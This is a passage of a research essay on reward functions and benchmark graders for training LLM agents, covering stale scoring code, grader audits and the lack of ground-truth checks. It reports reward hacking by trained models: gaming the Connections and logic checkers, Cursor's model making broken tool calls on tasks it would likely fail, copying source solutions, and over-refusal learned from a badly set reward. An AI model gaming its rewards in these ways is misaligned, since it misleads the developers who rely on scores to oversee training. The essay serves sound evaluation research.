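| Original | Short paraphrase | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Original | Copied passage | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Reworded summaries | Same short paraphrase | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Reworded summaries | Copied summary | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Order tool added | Correct answer from the tool | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
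| Order tool added | Refusal | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Training would then reinforce the wrong replies. In a GRPO group with two paraphrases and two copies, the original pipeline gives each paraphrase an advantage of +1 and each copy −1. The reworded summaries would reverse the signs, so the agent would learn to copy whatever the search returns.

Suppose a group of responses to the order question contains three correct answers and one refusal. The mean score is 0.325 and the standard deviation about 0.043, so the refusal gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each correct answer about −0.58. The agent learns to refuse, and also to call the new order tool less often, because the call is part of the discouraged trajectories. It may also find a reply that scores even higher. "Downloads are final" has nothing to do with the customer's order, but it scores 0.8 because it is copied word for word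 from the summary, contains no numbers and is brief.

A change to the system prompt can do similar damage. Suppose the company adds an instruction to the original pipeline's system prompt telling the agent to end each reply with "Phone line: 9 to 6." An agent that adds this to its paraphrase loses 0.3 points because the passage contains neither number, and another 0.1 for exceeding 12 words. It scores 0.6, while an agent that ignores the instruction scores 1.0.

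Adding the tool's output to the context only partly fixes the scoring of the order question. If the tool returns the record "Order 4417, arrival 9 June", the record supports the number 9. But only three of the reply's seven words occur in the record, so the reply still fails the overlap test. It scores 0.6, more than the refusal but less than the irrelevant quotation. The author chose word overlap for passages of prose, and it works poorly on database records.

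A more careful author would not have used word overlap. A test that compared meanings would still work on the reworded summaries, but it would usually need a language model, which is the solution the toolmakers sell. It would still fail on the order question if the developer forgot to give it the tool's output.

### What the code takes for granted

Hand-written scoring functions rely on several assumptions, often unstated, including one about the format of the output. *Reward design for RL, grounded in a structured-extraction task* (2026), a developer's worked example, extracts facts from military press releases. Its scoring function gives 0 to any output that isn't a structured record and scores the rest by the share of fields that match the answer key. An answer that names the Afghan province "paktia" loses credit if the key has "paktya", a spelling that occurs in 197 of the dataset's 4,822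 entries. The developer addresses this with a list of equivalent spellings, which covers only the variants that somebody has already noticed.

Formatting matters even in mathematics, where the answers are short. *TinyV* (2025) traces most wrongly rejected answers to ordinary words in the response or the answer key. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit that tested four configurations of widely used checkers on reference answers rewritten in mathematically identical forms. Depending on the configuration, the checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites, and two configurations of a single library disagreed on 49.9% of them. The grading code's settings are therefore part of the pipeline, and a developer who changes one can change the reward without touching the rule.

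A hand-written scoring function also assumes a particular source of data. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) describes two ways this can fail. A stored copy of the web can confirm an answer that was right when the copy was saved but has since become wrong. A logged summary of an agent's work can differ from what the agent ran, so code that scores the summary can give credit for work that never happened. The two faults need separate fixes, because an accurate log does not make an old web page current.

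Some scoring code depends on which actions are available. *Thinking with Programming Vision* (2025) trains a model to solve image problems with software tools. The researchers list the tools each task requires, such as a rotation tool for an upside-down image. If a task requires N tools, the first correct use of each earns 1/N. The model earns a reward for the whole sequence only if it runs the required tools in the prescribed order without redundant or incorrect steps. If a developer later added a tool that rotated and cropped an image in one call, a model could use it to solve the problem and still lose the sequence reward. Because the researchers cannot list every useful tool in advance, they add a bonus for optional tools that turn out to help, which they identify by comparing attempts.

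Lists of required tools become harder to maintain as an agent gains tools. Shopify's *Building Production Ready Agentic Systems* describes an assistant for shop owners whose tools had clear boundaries when there were fewer than 20 of them, but offered several ways to do the same task once there were more than 50. Scoring code that accepts only one of those ways will reject more good work as the toolset expands.

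The code may also assume that every episode ends with a final answer, and the developer may discard any attempt that does not. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how the coding company Cursor discarded attempts with invalid tool calls, and its model then learned to make broken calls on tasks it would probably fail. Discarding these attempts would have been harmless if the invalid calls had occurred at random. A pipeline change can also create new endings. If a support agent gains a tool for passing a customer to a colleague, the developer has to decide how to score a conversation that ends without a final answer.

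The relative weights of a scoring function's parts also depend on the pipeline. Corbitt's *How to Train Your Agent* describes an agent that answers questions by searching an email inbox. OpenPipe added about eight small rewards to the main reward for a right answer, including one for searching in fewer turns. OpenPipe also scored "I don't know" above a wrong answer, and the trained agent invented answers significantly less often than the untrained models it was compared with.

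Suppose that a right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores *k* and a wrong answer scores 0. If the agent is right with probability *p*, answering earns *p* on average, so it earns more than "I don't know" only when

p > k.

Suppose *k* is 0.3. An agent that is right half the time scores higher by answering than by saying "I don't know". If the developer then installs a more powerful search tool, the agent may at first use it badly, so that its success rate *p* falls to 0.2. Training then reinforces "I don't know", and the agent may stop practising with the tool before it learns to use it well. The value 0.3 may still reflect how much the developer dislikes wrong answers, but it no longer encourages the agent to attempt them, because it was suited only to the old pipeline's success rate.

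### Behaviour that the author did not foresee

Scoring code can also fail when nobody changes the pipeline, because training changes the policy. The author usually tests the code on the kinds of output the policy produces at the start of training, which become less typical as it continues.

Corbitt gives an example from the word game Connections, in which a player sorts 16 words into four groups of four. A colleague's model made little progress until about step 40, when its score rose sharply because it had learned to put every word in every group. The scoring code checked that each group contained the right words, but not that it contained only four. This mistake had been there from the start, but had no visible effect until the model tried such an answer. Gupta and Joshi report a similar result for a logic benchmark, where the model was supposed to infer a general rule but the checker tested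 only whether the predicted labels were correct. On up to 74% of hard tasks, one trained model listed the labels instead of finding a rule.

Better work can also fall outside the expected range. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three widely used mathematics checkers that use hand-written rules to decide when two answers are equal. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were right, but they accepted only 86% of right answers on average, and 78% on a difficult set of problems. Such rules can reject "180 minutes" when the answer key has "3 hours". The checkers wrongly rejected more answers from stronger models, which solved harder problems whose answers took more complicated forms.

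These rejections slowed learning. Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with one of the checkers and reached an average of 55.0% on six mathematics benchmarks. When a small language model rechecked the rejected answers, the average rose to 57.3%. However, their evidence that rejections increase with ability comes from comparing different models rather than following one model through training. Gupta and Joshi therefore still call it a hypothesis that checkers with an answer key become less accurate as a policy improves. The Connections example shows only that scoring can go from harmless to useless within a few dozen steps of a single run.

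Freezing the pipeline therefore gives limited protection. A developer also has to read the model's attempts during training, as Corbitt recommends, because the tests are least likely to have covered the newest behaviour.

### Experts who tune rewards by trial and error

Developers rarely get scoring code right at once, so they try a version, look at what the agent learns and adjust the numbers. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues asked whether this ties the reward to the set-up it was tuned in. They first surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts and found that 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error.

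The test task was a simulated creature on a small grid, with food in one corner and water in another. The creature is hungry at every step unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The true objective is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. A reward function assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst.

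The researchers took 5,196 such functions and trained ten agents with each, using Q-learning, a simple algorithm. They ranked the functions by how well the agents did on the true objective over the whole of training. Then they changed either the discount factor, which sets how much less later rewards count, or the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and ranked the functions again. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. τ was between 0.04 and 0.12, so a function's rank under one setting was almost unrelated to its rank under another.

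Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. Among 107 expert-written functions, the correlations between four algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. With one function, agents trained with DDQN averaged 232,055 steps without hunger over 5,000 episodes, while those trained with A2C averaged only 107. These totals cover the whole training period, so a low total can result from slow learning as well as from learning the wrong behaviour.

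Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students, design a reward for the task in an hour-long session. Participants tried 4.1 reward functions on average, and the researchers later retrained agents with every function under three standard algorithms. Of the 22 participants who had tried several functions and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts, 15 (68%) had overfitted, meaning that another function they had tried did much better than their final choice under at least one of the algorithms. This criterion is broad, because a final choice could do best under two algorithms and still count as overfitted because of the third.

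Moving the food and water was the closest test to a pipeline change. With the two in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 final reward functions (83%) led an ideal learner to the intended behaviour, but only 14 (47%) did with them in opposite corners. The other 16 had therefore failed to specify the task, even though most of them had worked in the easier layouts.

One participant's function gave a reward of 1.0 per step for being neither hungry nor thirsty and 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty. In the smaller of the study's two grids, the walk from water to food takes three steps in the easiest layout and nine in the hardest. The creature completes a three-step walk without becoming thirsty 73% of the time (0.9³) and a nine-step walk 39% of the time (0.9⁹). The reward function and the aim stayed the same across layouts, but when the walk was long, the best policy under that function was to stay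 hungry beside the water and receive 0.5 per step.

Most participants (83%) chose their numbers by judging how good each state was on its own. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over an episode, so small rewards for an easy state can add up to more than a large reward for a difficult one. The support agent's 0.4 for using the context and 0.1 for brevity also look sensible because each number seems to reflect the importance of one quality, but the agent learns from the totals.

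The study supports the claim that a reward designed by trial and error depends on the set-up it was designed for, but it covers only one small task and no language models. Booth and colleagues varied the algorithms, their settings and a layout, but not tools, retrieval or prompts. They could measure overfitting only because they had the true objective, and they recommend keeping such a measure separate from the reward used for learning. A developer whose agent writes research reports has no true objective to measure against.

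### Whether checks on the final state avoid the problem

One objection is that good scoring code should check the result and ignore how the agent reached it. For instance, the database comparison in *τ-bench* does not depend on tool names, prompt wording or the number of steps.

A theoretical result supports this objection. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which concerns how to infer rewards from demonstrations, calls a reward *r*′ "disentangled" from a set of dynamics if it leads to the same best policy as the true reward *r* under all of them:

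π*(r′, T) = π*(r, T) for every T in the set.

Here *T* is the transition model, and π* is the best policy for a given reward and transition model. *f-IRL* (2020) restates the paper's theorem that a reward disentangled from all possible dynamics can depend only on the state, not on the action.

Rewarding the support agent for specific actions can cause problems when its tools change. Suppose one reward is for calling the search tool and another is for getting the customer's booking right. As long as every booking change requires a search, both can lead to the same behaviour. Once the developer adds a tool that changes bookings directly, only the first reward encourages searches that no longer serve a purpose.

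The theorem gives a necessary condition, not a guarantee, since a reward can depend only on the state and still favour the wrong state. It also holds the set of possible states fixed, while pipeline changes often add new ones. Whether a final-state check survives therefore depends on what the developer changes:

| Pipeline change | Does a check on the final database survive? |
|---|---|
| Reworded prompts or retrieved passages | Yes, if the task itself stays the same |
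| A new tool that reaches the same result by another route | Yes |
| Longer or shorter conversations | Yes, unless a step limit cuts off good attempts |
| A tool that acts outside the database, such as sending emails | Only in part, because a wrong email leaves no record there |
| Renamed or reorganised database fields | No, until the developer updates the comparison |
| A new company rule, such as a shorter refund period | No, because the stored correct state is out of date |
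| A new acceptable outcome, such as store credit | No, because the check rejects it |

Scoring code that checks the final state therefore doesn't break with every pipeline change. Rewording a prompt, replacing a search system or adding an alternative tool would break code that looks for phrases and tool names, but would often leave a database comparison working. Final-state checks fail mainly when the developer changes what counts as success or where the agent's actions are recorded. Those changes are easier to anticipate because the developer usually makes them on purpose.

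Many tasks, however, leave no final state to check. The refund question ends with a reply, and the database is the same whether the reply is right or wrong.

When a task has no answer to check against, developers can sometimes create one. For the email agent, Corbitt's team gave batches of 20 emails to another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and had it write questions with answers found in those emails. They filtered out unrealistic questions and kept a few thousand, each with a stored answer. A judge then only had to decide whether the agent's reply agreed with the stored answer. This part of the reward would still work with a new search tool or a different prompt, because it does not depend on how the agent found the answer. It would fail if changes to the inbox made the stored answers out of date, and the method works only for questions that have a definite answer in the emails.

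## Measured failures of agent graders

Comparing the final database with its correct state remains valid after many pipeline changes, but only if the comparison program runs. In 2026 an outside researcher found that it had often not run on one public leaderboard. Other researchers have audited further benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing AI systems. Benchmark graders are the best-documented hand-written scoring functions for agents because many developers publish their grading code and the agents' trajectories, so outsiders can rescore the same work.

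A grader can fail a good attempt (a false rejection) or pass a bad one (a false acceptance). Several of the audits covered only one of these errors, so a benchmark found to have few false rejections may still have many false acceptances, or the reverse.

### Conversations that never reached the grader

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* introduced HAL, a leaderboard whose shared testing software was meant to eliminate common implementation bugs. HAL's developers ran nine models on the airline tasks of *τ-bench* with two kinds of agent software, one specific to the benchmark (Tool-Calling) and one for general use (the Generalist). In the published results for the 41 of 50 tasks whose solution reads or changes the database, the Generalist scored 13 points lower than Tool-Calling overall, and lower with eight of the nine models. A reader could conclude that using general-purpose agent software greatly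 reduces accuracy.

Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, traced the gap to the grader. *τ-bench* computes a reward only when a conversation formally ends. This happens when the agent calls a tool that ends it, such as the one that transfers the customer to a human, or when the simulated customer replies with a stop marker. The Generalist worked through the task, sent one closing message and exited. Unless the agent had already transferred the customer, the simulated customer usually sent no stop marker, so *τ-bench* never compared the databases. HAL then recorded a reward of zero, the same as for a failure. 98% of Tool-Calling's conversations reached the grader, but only 51% of the Generalist's. The ungraded conversations had a median of nine actions, far below any step limit, so the agent had not run out of steps.

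Liu corrected the scores by replaying the agents' recorded actions in the airline environment and applying the benchmark's reward rule. The Generalist agent's accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.43, matching that of the Tool-Calling agent, whose score barely changed.

Most of this gain came from tasks whose solution only reads the database. The benchmark's rule passes such a task whenever the database ends unchanged, so an agent that did nothing would also pass. Tool-Calling had always been graded as leniently, so the comparison is fair, but 0.43 probably overstates how often the Generalist helped the customer. On tasks that require a change to the database, where an idle agent fails, the Generalist's accuracy rose from 0.28 to 0.33. All 23 newly passed conversations on those tasks included the required change in the agent's own tool calls, so HAL had recorded solved tasks as failures.

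The tie is also an average across nine models, and the Generalist still trailed with seven of them, though mostly by a few points. With o4-mini, for example, its accuracy rose from 0.18 to 0.38, compared with 0.41 for Tool-Calling. Each model had only one or two runs, too few to tell whether such small differences are real.

A separate error had corrupted the saved trajectories. To find the correct final state, the *τ-bench* grader replays a reference solution in the environment the agent used, and the environment adds those steps to the agent's list of actions. HAL saved the whole list as the agent's work. Liu found the grader's steps in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 records, the agent had called no tools, yet the record showed the complete reference solution. A developer who trained another model to imitate these records would partly be training it on the reference solutions.

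Liu reported both errors on 3 September 2026, together with a third that had doubled the reported cost of only some runs. HAL's maintainers reproduced all three on their own archive, added notes dated 5 October to the leaderboard, and replied two days later. The airline page now describes the Generalist's scores as a lower bound that is not directly comparable with Tool-Calling's. The maintainers did not change the archived records, and anyone who downloaded them earlier has the errors without the notes.

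None of the three errors stopped a program or produced an implausible number. An accuracy of 0.30 looks normal for a hard benchmark, and the score doesn't show that half the conversations went ungraded.

### Old trajectories under new grading code

*τ²-bench*, a successor to *τ-bench*, includes a command that rescores saved trajectories after the grading code changes, which should keep old and new results comparable. Liu applied the command to public files from three sets of tasks.

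| Tasks | What changed | Notice to users | Effect of regrading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | Grading fixes in version 1.0.1 | A warning that scores were not comparable across versions | 4 of 136 pairwise rankings reversed; one model rose from ninth to joint fifth |
| Airline | New criteria for 14 of 50 tasks in version 1.0.0 | A list of fixes, with no warning about comparability | 77 of 800 results flipped, in both directions |
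| Telecom | The command misread four files and rebuilt the wrong environment | Warnings about single calls, but no error | The four scores fell by 59 to 82 points |

The telecom scores collapsed because the command recognised agents running in "solo" mode by looking for one particular agent's name. The four files came from a closely related solo-mode agent with a different name, so the command rebuilt the environment without the customer's tools. Every replayed call to one of those tools returned a "not found" message, and the command scored the resulting state anyway. One score fell from 0.99 to 0.17. Another file, whose agent had the expected name, kept its recorded score, which points to the name check as the cause. By 3 November the *τ²-bench* maintainers had not replied to the report, and a volunteer's fix was still waiting for approval.

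A developer would probably be suspicious of an 80-point fall. The airline change is easier to miss because it moved models' scores by only −7 to +2.5 points, but it still reversed the order of two models. The new criteria may well be better than the old ones, but it is a problem when a leaderboard lists scores from both versions in one column.

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia et al., 2026) reports similar disagreements on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks. The researchers reran the benchmark's graders on the saved outputs of five agents, each with 15 to 24 recorded passes. For each agent, two to nine of these passes became failures, and one or two recorded failures became passes. Grading the same output five times always gave the same result, so randomness in the grading code is an unlikely explanation.

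### Correct work that graders reject

HAL's correction applied the benchmark's rule where it had not run, on the assumption that the rule was right. Researchers have tested such rules by asking people whether the agents' work was good.

*AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,302 trajectories of four models carrying out web browser tasks from five benchmarks. Six experts on web agents reviewed the screenshots, actions and reasoning, and decided whether each attempt had succeeded. On a subset that two of them labelled, they agreed 89.3% of the time. The benchmarks' hand-written rules accepted only 55.9% of the attempts that the experts considered successful. Of the attempts the rules accepted, 83.8% were successful. For every 100 successful attempts, the rules therefore rejected 44 and also accepted about 11 failures.

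Many of the rejections came from differences that do not matter. One task was to find the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent answered in a full sentence that it was Acadia National Park, and failed because the rule accepted only the park's name.

The rejections did not affect all models equally, as the success rates on WebArena, one of the five benchmarks, show:

| Model | Success rate, experts | Success rate, rules |
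|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 18.4% |

Claude scored 24 points lower under the rules than under expert grading, but Qwen scored only 4 points lower, which put it ahead of GPT-4o. Each model attempted fewer than 100 tasks, so Qwen's small lead may be chance. The experts rated GPT-4o above Qwen on every benchmark where Lù and colleagues made this comparison.

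In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) re-examined 150 attempts that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. They concluded that 16 (10.7%) were successes and that in another 7 (4.7%) the task was impossible. One of the impossible tasks asked for the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery. In another, the agent met a search-engine error and then a test meant to keep out bots. Altogether, 15.3% of the failure verdicts were wrong (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%).

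This is compatible with the much larger figure of 44% because the denominators differ. Lù and colleagues measured the share of good attempts that the rules rejected, while Dong and colleagues measured the share of rejections that were wrong. On WebArena, the first study's figures imply that about 24% of rejections were wrong, and the second study found 5 of 23, or 22%. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since 93 of the 150 trajectories came from the collection Lù's team had published.

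Dong and colleagues found no wrong verdicts among 24 failures on WorkArena, which checks records and fields in business software. But OSWorld, which checks the final state of a desktop computer, had rejected 8 valid solutions out of 57 because they reached the goal in a way its developers had not foreseen. A final-state check avoids false rejections only if its author has described every acceptable state.

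These error rates also depend on who checks the verdicts. In the same audit, two language models labelled all 150 attempts, and two groups of people reviewed 104 of them, including every attempt on which the models disagreed. The share of those 104 verdicts judged wrong ranged from 7.7% for one of the models to 20.2% for one of the groups. Without screenshots, one model found 8 false rejections instead of 14, and the other found 6 instead of 10.

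Software tests also reject correct work. In SWE-bench Verified, an agent fixes a bug in a real program, and the fix must pass tests the agent has not seen. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, which OpenAI chose because its model o3 did not consistently solve them in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of the audited problems.

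In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required particular details of the code. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that is not in the problem description, so a correct repair fails if it uses a different name. In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that was not in the problem description. For example, one problem describes a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a change that fixed three faults.

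The 59.4% figure applies only to the problems OpenAI picked because its model struggled with them, not to the whole benchmark. Still, 82 problems were faulty, or at least 16% of the benchmark's 500, even though three experts had checked each problem in 2024 to remove this kind of fault.

Some models used information from their training data to pass the faulty tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly specify, and the model's reasoning shows that it had learned of the parameter from the software's release notes. A test that rejects most correct repairs can therefore reward familiarity with the published repair.

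Other benchmarks have also needed large corrections. In May 2026, Terminal-Bench (2026) released a version with fixes to 28 of its 89 tasks. Most of the agents it compared scored higher on the new version, by up to 12.1%, which suggests that the faults had mainly caused false rejections.

### Work that graders accept wrongly

False acceptances are harder to find because an auditor has to check successes that nobody has complained about. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) looked for them by comparing the descriptions of 34 tools in four benchmarks with the tools' code. Each tool was supposed to change something, such as a booking or a medical record.

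Their clearest case is MedAgentBench, which simulates a hospital's electronic health records. When an agent asks to add something to a record, the software returns "POST request accepted and executed successfully" but changes nothing. The benchmark's developers describe this deliberate simplification in their paper, but the agent isn't told about it. The grader looks for the success message in the transcript and then checks the content of the request. It doesn't read the record afterwards in any of the 150 tasks that involve writing to one. The published success rates on these tasks, which range from 0% to 71.33%, therefore measure whether agents sent the right request, not whether any record changed. Since the grader works as intended, this is misspecification rather than a grading error if the aim is an agent that keeps records correctly.

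A fault in *τ²-bench* shows that a broken tool can make a grader pass actions it should fail. One telecom tool adds data to a customer's phone line. According to its description, the line must be active, but the developers had disabled this check. Bellibatlu and colleagues built 1,120 sequences of actions in which the agent suspends a line, adds data to it and then reactivates it. The grader gave all of them full marks. After the researchers repaired the tool, it no longer added data to suspended lines, and the grader failed all 1,120 sequences. The researchers built these sequences to expose the fault, and none of the benchmark's own reference solutions triggers it, so the result does not measure how often ordinary agents benefit from it.

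A study of all 25 tools that change something in the AgentDojo benchmark found at least five that do not work as described. For example, one marks a calendar event as cancelled, but the event still appears when the agent lists the calendar. The true number may be higher, because the study's automatic checker missed most of the faults planted to test it.

Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, searched 2,385 trajectories from 15 benchmarks for credit that agents had not earned. They used a language model to review the evidence. In a test on 53 trajectories labelled by people, 94% of the cases it flagged were genuine, but it found only 76% of the genuine cases. Some benchmarks had no unearned credit in the sample, while in Frontier Science, a benchmark of scientific problems, 331 of 494 passing attempts had some. In most of these, the agent had searched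 for the source paper and copied its solution. Attempts that closely matched the source scored 0.850 on average, compared with 0.403 for the rest.

The copied solutions were often correct, so the grader made no error in accepting them. But the benchmark was meant to test whether agents could work out an answer, and its rule could not distinguish working one out from finding one. In another case, a benchmark called WildClawBench mistakenly gave full marks to an empty submission, though the agent had not used any trick to get them.

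### What this implies for training

None of these audits trained a model on the faulty graders, so what follows is inference from how GRPO works. A grading error that misleads readers of a leaderboard would also change the agent's behavior if the same grader supplied the reward during training.

Suppose an agent makes eight equally good attempts to change a booking. If all eight are graded, they get the same score and every advantage is zero. But if four score 1 and the other four end in a way that never triggers grading, and so count as zero, the graded attempts get advantages of +1 and the ungraded ones −1. Since the attempts differ consistently only in how they ended, the policy learns to end conversations in the way that triggers grading.

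In *τ-bench*, transferring the customer to a human always triggers grading, so training could raise an agent's score by teaching it to complete each booking and then transfer the customer needlessly. If the Generalist had learned only to end its conversations in a way that triggers grading, its recorded accuracy would have risen from 0.30 to 0.43, and its developer would probably have mistaken this for better service.

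Leaving the ungraded attempts out of the group could solve one problem but create another, as Cursor found when it discarded attempts with invalid tool calls. The developer has to find out why the ungraded attempts were missed and then grade them.

False rejections do little harm in training if the agent can easily avoid them. A rule that accepts only "Acadia National Park" would teach an agent to answer with just the name. The hidden tests in SWE-bench Verified could do more damage. If eight attempts all repair a fault correctly but only one happens to use the function name the tests require, that attempt gets an advantage of about +2.65 and the other seven get about −0.38 each, so training discourages seven correct repairs. If the successful attempt used the right name because the model remembered the published repair, training also reinforces that recall.

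False acceptances that are rare on a leaderboard can become common in training, as they did with the faulty checkers of Egashira and colleagues. If a policy once added data to a suspended line in *τ²-bench* and earned full marks while other attempts failed, it would become more likely to do so again. MedAgentBench's reward gives no credit for checking that a record has changed, so an agent trained on it would get no practice in noticing failed writes, which occur in real systems.

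Changes to the grading code matter most when they affect only part of a group of attempts. If different machines run different versions, two identical attempts can get different scores, so one gets a higher advantage only because of the version that graded it. When the same version grades the whole group, the scores remain comparable, although the behaviour that earns a reward may change from one training step to the next.

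### Safeguards and what they depend on

Liu proposes that every leaderboard report the graded fraction, the share of attempts that reached the grader. Readers who saw "accuracy 0.30, graded 51%" would have had reason not to compare the Generalist with Tool-Calling. The equivalent in training is to store "not graded" separately from a score of zero and to count both in every group. This requires a log of whether the grader ran. HAL had none, and the audit could reconstruct one only because the grader's actions had been left in the agents' records. In the first count, published in September, Liu looked for those actions only at the end of each record and missed 73 graded conversations. It would be more reliable to label each recorded action as the agent's, the simulated customer's or the grader's, and to run the reference solution in a separate environment.

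Another proposal is to pin the evaluator version by recording the exact grading code and task data behind each score. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page on how that research group runs the benchmark, gives an example. The group numbers its versions and keeps a dated list of changes. In February 2026 it upgraded the agent software, the environments and the limit on how much text a model may use, and called the result version 2.0.0. When it retested important models, their scores improved significantly. Its main chart now shows only results from that version onwards. In a training run, a pinned version keeps the scoring rule constant, including any faults it already has. A developer who later finds a fault can tell which scores it affected, but needs the saved trajectories to correct them.

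When the grading code changes, Liu recommends running the new version on old trajectories and publishing every result that differs. The regrading command should also stop with an error if too many replayed tool calls give different results from the originals, which would have caught the telecom failure. Shao and colleagues advise repeating an audit whenever the tasks, agents, agent software or graders change, since a stronger agent may find a shortcut that earlier ones missed.

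Regrading works only if the saved material is complete. Sediqin and colleagues could not run the graders for 11 of their 108 tasks outside the original environment, and the auditors of computer-use agents found fewer errors without screenshots. A developer who keeps only the scores from a training run cannot regrade anything. Even with full records, regrading cannot undo what the policy has already learned. The developer would have to retrain from a copy of the model saved before the fault appeared.

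A list of differences also does not show which version of the grader is right. The regrade of the Generalist was convincing because *τ-bench* already had a rule that both sides of the comparison accepted, and the grader had failed to apply it. For the 77 airline results that flipped, someone can read the airline's policy and work out what the agent should have done. If a new version of the scoring code changed the scores of 77 research reports, the developer would have no such rule and would have to read the reports. The graded fraction is the only one of these safeguards that needs no trusted rule, because a developer can check in a log whether the grader ran even when nobody can say whether its score was right.

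## What is lost when no ground-truth check exists

To find out whether a grader's score is right, a developer needs something outside the scoring function, such as an answer key or the airline policy that settles a disputed booking. During training, developers use this ground-truth check to calibrate the scoring function, find individual errors, and decide when to stop.

Calibration means working out what a score is worth. If the scoring function accepts a share *a* of wrong answers and rejects a share *b* of right ones, the earlier formula for the average score can be turned round:

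accuracy = (average score − a) / (1 − a − b).

A developer who reads a few hundred replies can estimate the scoring function's error rates, *a* and *b*, and then correct thousands of scores. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) builds a statistical test on this idea, estimating a judge's error rates from a small set of labelled answers. Without labels, an average score of 0.5 could correspond to almost any accuracy. The accuracy is 0.5 if the scoring function makes no mistakes, 0.6 if *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.3, and zero if the function accepts half of all wrong answers.

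Removing a suspected bias also takes labels, because a judge's scores alone cannot show whether its preference for a feature, such as length, is a bias or a correct response to quality. Judges often favour long answers, so a developer might adjust the scores for length. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that this adjustment helps when the extra length is padding. But in SummEval, a collection of summaries with human quality scores, the longer summaries tended to be better, and the adjustment made the judge worse at picking out the best ones (0.43 with the adjustment, 0.52 without).

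A ground-truth check also identifies the trajectories where the score is wrong, so someone can read them to find the cause. In the HAL audit, replaying the conversations showed which ones contained the right booking but scored zero.

Without a ground-truth check, the trainer cannot tell when to stop, because over-optimisation means that the true reward falls while the proxy reward rises. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training score peaked at or near the end of every run, even when a stronger panel of judges rated the results highest midway through.

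### Why a change in the score is ambiguous

Suppose a support agent answers 70% of questions correctly, and its scoring function accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. The average score is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.66. The table gives two explanations for each course the score might take next.

| Average score | Explanation in the agent | What to do | Explanation in the scoring | What to do |
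|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls to 0.50 | The policy got worse: accuracy fell to 50% | Return to an earlier copy of the model | The scorer is stale: it now rejects 33% of right answers | Update the scoring function |
| Rises to 0.82 | The policy learned: accuracy rose to 90% | Keep training | The policy is hacking: 63% of its wrong answers now pass | Stop and repair the scoring function |
| Stays at 0.66 | Nothing changed | Carry on | Accuracy fell to 50%, but 42% of wrong answers now pass | Stop and repair the scoring function |

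Without a ground-truth check, a developer can misread why a score changed and apply the wrong remedy. A developer who blames the policy for a drop in score caused by an outdated scorer will discard a good model and keep the bad scorer. One who mistakes reward hacking for learning will keep reinforcing it.

Without a ground-truth check, a developer can still rule out some causes of a falling score. If the score falls after a pipeline change, the developer can run the old policy in the new pipeline. If the old policy's score also falls, training is not the cause. But a new search tool may have made the replies worse, or the scoring code may have stopped recognising good ones, and the score would fall in either case. To find out which happened, somebody has to read the replies or compare them with something other than the score.

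### The argument from shared errors

A developer with no answer key might hope to manage with a second opinion, such as another judge. There is an argument that this cannot fully replace a ground-truth check:

1. Correcting a proxy requires evidence that is independent of it.
2. Without a ground-truth check, all such evidence comes from other proxies: another judge, a panel of judges or human ratings.
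3. Optimisation favours behaviour that exploits the errors these proxies share.
4. The developer can therefore measure misspecification only relative to another proxy, and agreement between proxies does not show that either is right.

A theorem in *Multi-Agent Screening* (Chang and Zhang, 2026) supports the need for independent evidence. It concerns AI agents that decide which items, such as research papers, a human expert should see. The theorem assumes that all the agents perceive an item through the same set of features, and that among items with the same features, their votes are unrelated to quality. The pattern of votes then does not depend on how likely items with given features are to be good, so no statistic computed from the votes can distinguish a correct consensus from a mistaken one.

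For instance, several judges might all accept any support reply that quotes a passage. If 90% of such replies are right, the judges' acceptances are right 90% of the time. If the company then adds an archive of expired policies and only 10% of such replies are right, the judges' accuracy falls to 10%, but they still cast the same votes and agree with one another.

Adding judges of the same kind does not help. Whatever rule combines the votes, its error rate is at least

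E[min(η(Z), 1 − η(Z))].

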